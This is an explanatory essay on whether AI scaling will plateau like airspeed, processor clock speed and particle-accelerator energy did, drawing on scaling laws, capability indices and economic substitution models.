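# How AI scaling differs from technology trends that plateaued

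## What is the argument from past plateaus, and where might AI differ?

Many technologies improve for decades on one simple measure of performance and then stop improving. Aircraft speeds rose for much of the twentieth century and flattened in the 1970s. Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, rose until the 2000s and then flattened too. Records like these, which track one number over time, are called single-metric trends. A trend that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off is an S-curve, or sigmoid, and the long flat stretch at the top is a plateau.

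Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language, have also improved rapidly. Since about 2019, they have become far more capable as developers put more computation and data into them, a practice known as scaling. Judging whether AI will plateau as aircraft speed did involves questions about engineering and money, and about how to reason from old cases to a new one.

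### The argument

"AI scaling myths" is the best-known statement of the argument from past plateaus. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in June 2024, with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when."

Narayanan and Kapoor accept scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text shrink by a predictable amount as developers increase its size, data and computation. They deny that this finding predicts what users care about, which is the new abilities a bigger model will have. Those abilities have kept appearing so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no exponential trend continues forever and that "the trendline itself contains no clue that it is about to plateau." Their two examples are clock speed and aircraft speed. AI might have a couple more factors of ten of scaling ahead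 of it, or none, and the past trend can't show which because continuing is ultimately a business decision.

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Aircraft speed and processor clock speed rose steadily for decades.
2. Both then flattened, and nothing in their earlier records showed when they would.
3. AI capability is a trend of the same kind.
4. So AI progress will flatten too, and its record so far does not show when.

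The argument depends mostly on step 3. This step places AI in a reference class, which is the set of past cases forecasters use to predict a new one. The class here has two members, both of which flattened. These two cases prove that a long, smooth trend can stop without warning, but to estimate how often trends do so, one would also have to count the trends that kept going.

The mathematics of the logistic, the standard S-curve, supports step 2. On this curve, a quantity y grows at the proportional rate r(1 − y/K), where r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity grows at 0.99r. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the same quantity would be at 0.1% of it and grow at 0.999r. Real data are too noisy to tell those two rates apart, so we can learn a good deal about r from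 early observations but almost nothing about K. The slowdown becomes visible only later, and halfway to the ceiling the growth rate has dropped to half of r. A trend that ends because companies lose interest need not follow a logistic at all. It can stop abruptly, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe for clock speed.

### Some day, soon, or below a given level

People use the argument to support three claims: that AI progress will stop some day, that it will stop soon, and that it will stop below some particular level of capability, such as that of a skilled professional. It supports some of these claims much better than others.

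Progress will almost certainly stop some day, because energy and matter are finite and no physical process grows forever. The aircraft example is hardly needed to show this. But the claim would be true even if the plateau came two centuries from now, so it is of little use to anyone planning for the next decade.

The claim that progress will stop soon is in tension with step 2. If a trend's record contains no clue about when the trend will end, it can't show that the end is near. Narayanan and Kapoor did offer other evidence for "soon," chiefly that developers were already using all the readily available training data. But in their December 2024 follow-up essay, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they called it premature to declare the death of model scaling, so their position looks closer to "it could be any time" than to "soon."

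To claim that progress will stop below a given level, one has to know roughly where the ceiling, K, lies, and that is the hardest thing to estimate from early data. Past plateaus do not help much either. The airspeed record stands at about 3,500 km/h, many times faster than any bird, so the speed of birds was no guide to the ceiling for aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is virtually no chance that scaling alone will produce artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person), but their reasons are mostly separate from the plateau argument. They doubt that language models can do much beyond the kinds of task in their training data. Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that all growth ends and asks anyone who rules out a particular level to produce the model behind the forecast.

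### What goes into AI progress

AI capability depends on at least five inputs, though Step 3 treats it as one trend. The dispute over the analogy is largely about how those inputs relate to each other.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train or run a model. Data is the material the model learns from, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens. Algorithms are the design of the model and the recipe for training it. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance they get from a given amount of computation, and multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three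 each year. On these estimates, effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year, and algorithms supplied about 40% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

Developers first combine compute, data and algorithms in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The fourth input, post-training, comes afterward. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. The fifth input is inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model. Developers can increase it by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

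These inputs are not independent. Post-training and inference run on much the same chips as pretraining, so a chip shortage would limit all three.

### Three ways of measuring it

AI has no agreed unit of progress comparable to kilometers per hour for speed, and the current debate relies mostly on three imperfect measures.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average error of a pretrained model in predicting text it has not seen. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Suppose it assigns 0.5. The error is then −ln 0.5, or about 0.69; with a probability of 0.8 it would be about 0.22. Averaging over all N tokens in a test text gives the loss:

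loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Because loss is a logarithm, these slopes mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and has risen by about 17% a year since.

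How much this matters is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that perplexity is more or less irrelevant to end users, while Pachocki considers progress in prediction the key to understanding the whole arc of AI advances. Kaplan (2026), who works at Anthropic, a rival developer, points out a plainer limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different data sets and different ways of cutting text into tokens give different scores, which also makes it hard to compare companies.

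The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models instead. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. Epoch AI set the arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale, like the Elo ratings of chess players, has no maximum. The scores are therefore useful mainly for showing changes in the rate of progress. The best score among models without built-in reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

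METR's time horizon is the easiest of the three to picture. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the tasks, which range from small operations on a computer to research engineering in machine learning. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, has the model attempt it several times, and calculates the horizon from the results. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, using METR's figures, gives a time horizon of 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and more than two hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from late 2025. That is an increase of at least 200 times, or between seven and eight doublings, in about three years. A two-hour horizon means that the model fails about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, not that it works for two hours. The measure is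 also becoming harder to apply to the most capable models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Whether a trend shows a plateau can depend on the measure chosen. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the unusually large GPT-4.5 did better. Over the same interval, the ECI rose from 126 to 153. Someone who tracked AI progress by loss, as one might track aviation progress by airspeed, could reasonably have announced a plateau in 2025, even though the ECI was then rising faster than before.

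Something similar applies to the 2024 essay "AI scaling myths." Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130, came out a week before the essay, and within two years the best score was 32 points higher. So if "already done" meant AI capability in general, the claim was wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about bigger models and more training data, and OpenAI's loss figures for the following year and a half fit that narrower claim much better.

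### What a difference has to do

The argument from past plateaus assumes that whatever flattened an earlier trend is also affecting AI, or will. A difference between AI and the earlier technology weakens the argument only if it concerns that cause, and most differences between AI and aircraft don't. Suppose aircraft speeds flattened because flying faster burned more fuel than passengers would pay for. Then, although it is irrelevant that AI is software and an airliner is metal, the comparison depends heavily on what customers will pay for a more capable model.

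A claimed difference between AI and earlier technologies also has to be real. If aircraft and processors also drew on several inputs and plateaued anyway, then having several inputs is not enough to keep AI from plateauing. Even a real difference removes only one reason to expect a plateau. AI could still plateau for a reason that aircraft designers never faced, such as a shortage of human writing to learn from.

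The causes Narayanan and Kapoor give for these plateaus are commercial. They say chipmakers stopped chasing clock speed because further gains were costly and mostly pointless, and the aircraft market came to prefer fuel efficiency. Showing that AI has no physical ceiling nearby therefore doesn't fully answer their argument, because companies can stop well short of a ceiling.

Those who think AI differs rely mainly on three claims. First, AI progress draws on several inputs, so developers who run short of one may be able to use more of another. Second, capability may have no ceiling close above today's systems. Third, AI can do part of the research that improves AI, whereas a faster airliner did little to speed up the design of the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure AI's effect on AI research inside one company.

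Skeptics have two main replies. First, much of the evidence for steady progress comes from tests with a maximum score. According to Epoch AI, these tests tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning they stop separating better models from worse ones, so rising scores cannot show that capability has no ceiling. Second, every input depends on chips, electricity and money. For this reason, *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current growth of compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

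## Did the technologies that flattened really depend on one input?

Technologies that plateaued usually depended on more than one input or method. People who expect AI to avoid a plateau like airspeed's often say that older technologies improved along one dimension while AI improves along several, but this confuses a single metric with a single input. A graph of top airspeed shows one number because its maker chose to plot one. Finding out how many inputs and methods raised that number requires looking at the engineering history.

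### Airspeed

Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official airspeed record in Paris in 1906, at 41 km/h. Propeller aircraft had raised it to 755 km/h by April 1939. Propellers were then close to their limit, because the blade tips reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does and lose efficiency there. A jet, the Gloster Meteor, set the next official record in November 1945, at 976 km/h. Jets reached 1,822 km/h in 1956, 2,681 km/h in 1962 and 3,332 km/h in May 1965.

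The current air speed record dates from July 28, 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, flew at 3,530 km/h. The pilot, Eldon Joersz, recalled in a release from FAI (2016), the federation that ratifies these records, that the crew had hoped for 2,200 mph (about 3,540 km/h) and missed by 7 mph. Even their target was only about 6% above the 1965 record, and the SR-71 had first flown in 1964. So the climb effectively ended in 1965, after a decade in which the record had grown to two and a half times its earlier level. Growth nearly stopped at that point instead of slowing gradually, as it would on a logistic curve.

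It was physically possible to fly faster than the record that still stands. In October 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached 7,274 km/h with a pilot on board, about twice the record speed. It doesn't count because the official class is for aircraft that take off under their own power. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the halt to ramjets (jet engines that compress air by their own forward speed) reaching their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to build anything better. The first explanation looks wrong, because an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, the X-7, reached Mach 4.31, or roughly 4,600 km/h, in the 1950s. The second fits the evidence much better, though it is a remark in a blog post rather than a history of the industry.

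Physics did make it harder to fly faster. Air that an aircraft brings to rest against its skin heats up by about v²/2c, where v is the speed and c is the heat capacity of air (about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree). At the SR-71's record speed of 980 meters a second, the rise is about 480 °C. Doubling the speed quadruples the rise, so each increase in speed requires more exotic materials.

Each doubling of an airliner's speed saves half as much time as the one before. An Atlantic crossing of 5,600 km takes 6.2 hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3.1 hours, and doubling it again saves only another 1.6. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew at about 2,000 km/h, but airlines retired it in 2003 and have not replaced it.

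### Clock speed

Chip designers raised clock speed in several ways at once. They made transistors smaller, lowered the voltage, and split each instruction into shorter steps. The heat a chip gives off is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so for decades falling voltages offset the extra heat from faster clocks. In the mid-2000s voltages stopped falling much, and faster clocks began to make chips hotter. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and its fastest desktop chips two decades later reached about 6. Here too the limit was partly cost, since enthusiasts have passed 9 gigahertz by cooling chips with liquid helium.

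The number of transistors on a chip kept rising after clock speed plateaued in about 2005. *Big and Small* (2010) describes a doubling about every 18 months, sustained for 40 years. That Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion. Designers used the extra transistors to add more processors working side by side. Whether the industry appears to have plateaued therefore depends on which measure is plotted.

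### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are the strongest evidence that a supply of new methods does not guarantee continued growth. An accelerator uses electric fields to drive charged particles, such as protons and electrons, to very high energies, and physicists study what comes out when the particles collide. Heavier new particles take more energy to create, so collision energy became the field's main measure. It is given in electronvolts (eV), and MeV, GeV and TeV mean a million, a billion and a trillion electronvolts.

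The Livingston plot, named after the physicist M. Stanley Livingston, graphs accelerator energy against time. In June 1980, Panofsky, who ran the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, published a version in *Needs versus means in high-energy physics* that showed energy rising tenfold about every seven years since the early 1930s. He pointed out that every technology on the plot had reached a saturation point and that a new one had, "so far," always taken over.

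*Accelerators and Detectors* (Panofsky and Breidenbach, 1998) explains what stopped each accelerator design. Electrostatic machines push a particle once through a large voltage and reach only about 10 MeV. The cyclotron, from the 1930s, sends particles around in a magnetic field and gives them a small push on each lap. Its timing depends on every lap taking equally long, which stops being true as the particles near the speed of light. In the mid-1940s, Edwin McMillan and Vladimir Veksler independently found that particles can stay in step with the accelerating voltage, which made the synchrotron possible. Its magnetic field strengthens as the particles gain energy, so they stay on one narrow track. Strong focusing, an arrangement of magnets that squeezes the beam, then let designers use much smaller magnets for the same energy.

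Colliding two beams head-on gave another large gain. When a proton of energy E hits a stationary one, the energy available to make new particles is only about √(2Emc²), where mc² is the energy in the proton's mass, about 1 GeV. When two protons of energy E collide head-on, 2E is available. For protons of 7,000 GeV, *Modern and Future Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2020) gives about 120 GeV with a stationary target and 14,000 GeV in a head-on collision. Next came superconducting magnets, which can bend higher-energy particles around a ring of a given size.

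These inventions improved accelerators more than extrapolating from earlier machines would have predicted. According to *The International Linear Collider* (2007), Enrico Fermi used Livingston's curve to predict a 1994 accelerator costing $170 billion. His half-joking design was a ring of magnets around the Earth, which would have produced collisions of about 3 TeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has reached 13.6 TeV in a tunnel 27 km around.

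Growth in collider energy still slowed. CERN's first proton collider, which opened in 1971, reached 63 GeV. The Tevatron near Chicago, which began colliding beams in 1987, reached 1.96 TeV, about 31 times as much. The LHC opened 22 years after the Tevatron and has reached seven times its energy. Shiltsev and Zimmermann put the earlier pace at tenfold a decade until the early 1990s. At that pace, a sevenfold gain would have taken about eight years.

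Experts were slow to agree that anything had changed. In 1998 Panofsky and Breidenbach still wrote that exponential growth appeared to be sustained. *High Energy Colliders*, a review written when CERN planned to open the LHC in 2005, expected the LHC to continue the trend almost exactly. But Tigner wrote in *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?* (2001) that the pace had slowed dramatically about ten years earlier. This supports the claim that a trend's past record is a poor guide to when it will end.

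### Cost or physics?

Much of the growth in particle accelerators' energy came from building larger machines. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) compares today's accelerators with an early cyclotron 32 cm across. Accelerators have since become about 30,000 times larger and reach nearly ten million times the energy. Better technology accounts for two to three of those seven factors of ten, or roughly 30 to 40% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is close to algorithms' share of the gain in AI's effective compute.

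In a proton ring, the energy of each beam in TeV is 0.3 × B × ρ, where B is the strength of the magnets in tesla and ρ is the radius of the bend in kilometers. The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla and its bending radius is 2.8 km, which gives 7 TeV. Designers can double the energy by doubling either the magnet strength or the radius, so the two are perfect substitutes in the formula, though stronger magnets and longer tunnels both cost money.

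Funding ran short even though collision energy was getting cheaper. Tigner estimates that the cost per GeV fell about tenfold over 40 years, before correcting for inflation. Energy rose almost 2,000-fold over the same period, so the price of a new facility rose about 200-fold. In 1993 the US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring in Texas with a planned circumference of 83 km, after construction had begun. At its planned 40 TeV, it would have matched the earlier rate of energy growth if it had opened around 2000.

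Physicists disagree about how much cost is to blame for the plateau in particle accelerators. Tigner says that the technical limits are soft and far off, at tens of TeV for electron machines and hundreds for proton machines. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, argues that the only difference between the canceled American machine and the LHC was the willingness to see the project through. But Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev (2026), in *Muon Collider*, argue that the traditional designs have little room left to scale.

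The two accounts are compatible because physics determined how quickly costs rose with energy, while governments decided at what energy to stop. On every lap of a ring, an electron radiates away energy in proportion to E⁴/R, where E is the electron's energy and R is the ring's radius. Suppose the tunnel and magnets cost aR and the equipment that restores the lost energy costs bE⁴/R. The total cost is lowest when R = E²√(b/a), where it equals 2E²√(ab). Doubling the energy therefore quadruples the cost, even with the best choice of radius.

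Replacement methods exist, but no one has built a collider with them yet. Muons are about 200 times heavier than electrons and radiate far less, so Palmer and colleagues' design for a 10 TeV muon collider needs a ring only 11.4 km around. Physicists first proposed muon colliders in 1968, and supporters now hope to build one around the middle of this century. *Ultimate Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2023) reports that plasma experiments accelerate particles at around 10 billion volts per meter, about a hundred times what the best conventional equipment achieves.

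The next large collider will probably not raise the energy record. CERN's (2026) preferred successor to the LHC is an electron–positron collider for precision measurements, which would run at no more than about 350 GeV. A decision is due by 2028, and the funding plan is still to come. CERN Courier's *FCC feasibility study complete* (2025) gives the cost as 15.3 billion Swiss francs. It also gives a date for a possible 85 TeV proton collider in the same tunnel, which would raise the record in the early 2070s, some six decades after the LHC.

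| Trend | What drove it | Did the methods replace one another? | What ended the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record airspeed | Propellers, then jets; rockets outside the official class | Yes | Rising cost and weak demand; faster craft already existed |
| Clock speed | Smaller transistors, lower voltage, shorter steps | No, they worked together | Heat, at the cooling costs buyers would accept |
| Accelerator energy | Five or more designs and inventions, plus sheer size | Partly; later machines also combined them | Costs that physics made steep and governments would not meet |

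### Manheim on choosing the metric

David Manheim draws a more hopeful lesson from processors. Computer makers and buyers never wanted transistor density for its own sake. When density stopped improving on schedule in the 2010s, related measures such as energy used per computation and cost per transistor kept improving, because what people wanted did not face the same limit as density. Manheim expects something similar in AI, where the various measures of progress will probably hit limits, but that does not mean AI capabilities will.

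This is a good argument against reading too much into any one flat line, but it works only if the goal is fixed in advance. Some measure of almost any technology is always improving, so an optimist who chooses the measure afterward can never be wrong. For example, fifty years of better fuel economy have not helped a passenger whose goal in 1976 was to cross the Atlantic faster.

The other weakness is that progress on a second measure may be a poor substitute for progress on the first. While the collision energy of accelerators stalled, their luminosity, which determines how many collisions a machine produces, kept climbing. *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that CERN has shut the LHC for four years to raise its luminosity further. Shiltsev and Zimmermann give a rough rule that the mass of the heaviest particle a proton collider can discover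 scales as E^(2/3) × L^(1/6), where E is the collision energy and L is the total luminosity collected over time. Ten times the luminosity therefore raises that mass by a factor of about 1.5, and matching the effect of a tenfold rise in energy would take 10,000 times the luminosity.

A metric can also exaggerate progress while a trend continues. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that the logarithm of energy is the right measure of what a collider can discover. If so, decades of exponential growth in energy produced only steady progress in physics. Similarly, AI's effective compute has grown exponentially, while its gains on the ECI are counted in points.

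### Which contrasts with AI survive

Technologies that plateaued also had several inputs, and some combined them as AI does. Aircraft designers mostly replaced one engine with another, but the Large Hadron Collider uses phase locking, strong focusing, colliding beams and superconducting magnets together, much as a current AI model uses pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute. A technology can also plateau well before it reaches a physical limit. Airspeed, for example, levelled off at half the speed that a piloted aircraft had already reached.

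The time it takes to introduce a new method is a better contrast. Physicists made the case for the LHC in 1984, according to CERN's *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized*, and it opened in 2009. In AI, reasoning models sped up the rise in ECI scores within two years of first appearing. AI developers can also try ideas on small models before paying for a large one. Accelerator physicists have test facilities, but they must still commit to one final machine and wait a generation to learn whether it succeeds.

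AI also has more backers. The US Congress could end the Superconducting Super Collider on its own, and no rival was building another machine of that energy. Several companies in the United States and China train leading AI models, so the loss of one would matter less. This protection would weaken if training runs became so expensive that only one or two companies could afford them, or if investors lost confidence in all the companies at once.

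The largest remaining difference is demand. Passengers valued each increase in airspeed less than the last, and collider physicists have no customers to pay for a bigger ring. More capable AI can take on new kinds of paid work, so the value of further improvements need not shrink in the same way. But this depends on future buyers being willing to cover rising costs. AI might lower those costs by helping with AI research, although clock speed stalled even after engineers had spent decades using computers to design computers.

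## Can one input to AI progress replace another?

Having several inputs protects a technology from a plateau only if more of one can make up for a shortage of another. Jets could replace propellers, but smaller transistors could not keep clock speeds rising once voltages stopped falling. AI developers face the same problem when they run short of text or chips, and how well they can work around it depends on which input is scarce and which one they try to use in its place.

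### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one easily makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. For most shippers, road and rail are substitutes, while trucks and drivers are complements. The constant-elasticity formula puts a number on this:

Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, X and Z are the two inputs, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, determines how easily X replaces Z. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of 2 means that when X becomes 1% cheaper relative to Z, a cost-minimizing producer raises the ratio of X to Z by 2%. Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

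Suppose a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. X then rises 100-fold while Z stays at 1. If ρ is 0.5, output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches √(XZ), which gives 10. If ρ is −1, output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98, and no increase in X can raise it above 2.

| ρ | Elasticity | Output after a 100-fold rise in X | Highest output X alone can reach |
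|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | No limit |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

A shortage of one input, Z, creates a ceiling on output only when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Even then, the ceiling may be far above current output. At an elasticity of 0.8, output can still rise 16-fold with Z fixed. The ceiling is proportional to Z, so if Z is scarce but keeps growing, progress slows but doesn't stop.

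### Compute and algorithms

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two. If a new method reaches a given score with a third of the computation, a training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations with that method performs like a run of 3 × 10²⁵ with the old one. If this assumption is right, better algorithms could keep raising capability even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

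Algorithmic efficiency seems to grow quickly, but the rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess for all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Forethought used a much lower figure of threefold a year.

But much of this progress may have depended on growing compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To account for this gain, they removed one improvement at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of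 two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

Most of the missing factor appears only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An algorithm whose advantage grows with compute is called scale-dependent.

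The new design's advantage grows with compute because its error falls faster. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls as C^(−s) with the old design and as C^(−t) with the new one, where C is compute and t is larger than s. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(t/s). The new design's advantage, the ratio of these two amounts of compute, therefore grows as C^(t/s − 1). If t is 20% larger than s, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

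Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The first two are scale-dependent and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

This makes compute and algorithms look more like complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. The smaller of the two inputs then determines capability, and the elasticity of substitution is zero. The actual relationship is probably somewhere between this case and the simple product, since there were still modest savings at small scale.

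There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 88% figure. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year before its February 2026 analysis without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report, warns that the benefits of new model designs and datasets often shrink, rather than grow, as the compute budget increases, so the company tests each change on a series of increasingly large models. This is compatible with the 88% figure if most small improvements fade with scale and developers keep the few that don't.

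How much algorithmic progress would remain if compute were frozen also depends on the period measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To find the gain without extra compute, the company would have to run its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold, which is smaller but still large. The example is a fair argument against discounting future algorithmic progress by 88%, because a comparison with LSTMs spans a decade of growth in compute, while a company's own comparison spans a few months. But Davidson has to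 guess how companies measure their gains, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

Better data can also save compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 analysis by Patel and Han, combined each year's public training recipes with each year's public text collections from 2019 to 2025. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by 3.7. These savings seem to overlap, as with the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues combined. Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, but 12.0 × 3.7 is 44, while their joint figure of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The data savings also come mostly from filtering the same web pages more carefully, which developers can do only a limited number of times.

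### Model size and data

A formula from 2022 makes it possible to calculate how far a larger model can make up for a shortage of text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted their pretraining loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The formula is often called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

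DeepMind's original constants, published in 2022, were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted the formula again using 240 of the data points, read off a published graph. The original constants implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the 20 DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla. One of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed that the error came from a setting that made the fitting program stop too early.

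| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the 2024 constants give a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The 0.081 comes from the model's limited size and the 0.075 from its limited data. Halving the data raises the data term to 0.097, and a model 2.4 times larger would bring the loss back down to 1.97. With a quarter of the data, the model would have to be 15 times larger. With an eighth, no model would be large enough, because the data term grows by more than the 0.081 that a larger model could remove.

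The same limit applies to a developer who wants to improve on Chinchilla without new text. An infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would reach a loss of about 1.89. A model eight times Chinchilla's size, trained on eight times as much data, would reach about the same loss.

These results closely match the constant-elasticity formula. Because α and β are almost equal, the avoidable loss behaves like an output with a ρ of about −0.35, or an elasticity of about 0.74. Model size and data are therefore complements, though not extreme ones. A developer can comfortably work with half the ideal amount of text, but not with a tenth.

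The calculation depends on the formula being accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Chinchilla's main results hold under three different ways of counting parameters. But *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact instead of contributing separate terms, and in most cases it predicts the loss of unseen training runs better. So the exact point at which a larger model stops helping is uncertain. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once, but developers who are short of text now repeat it.

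### Making scarce text go further

Text is growing much more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. At that rate, developers who split new compute evenly between model size and data, as they should under the corrected formula, need twice as much text every year.

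The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. A 2023 study, described in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), found that about four passes through the data worked almost as well as fresh text, and that repetition kept helping until about 16 passes but had stopped helping by 40.

A newer paper, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), shows that the limit depends on model size and training length. It compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87 to 102% as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. At half value, five passes over a text are worth about as much as three times that amount of fresh text,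 and ten passes about 5.5 times.

When unique data is limited, adding compute can eventually make a model worse. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repeating data grows almost in proportion to (R − 1)N/U, where R is the number of passes over the data, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. A larger model and more passes therefore both increase the extra loss. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curves reach the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and any further compute raises the loss.

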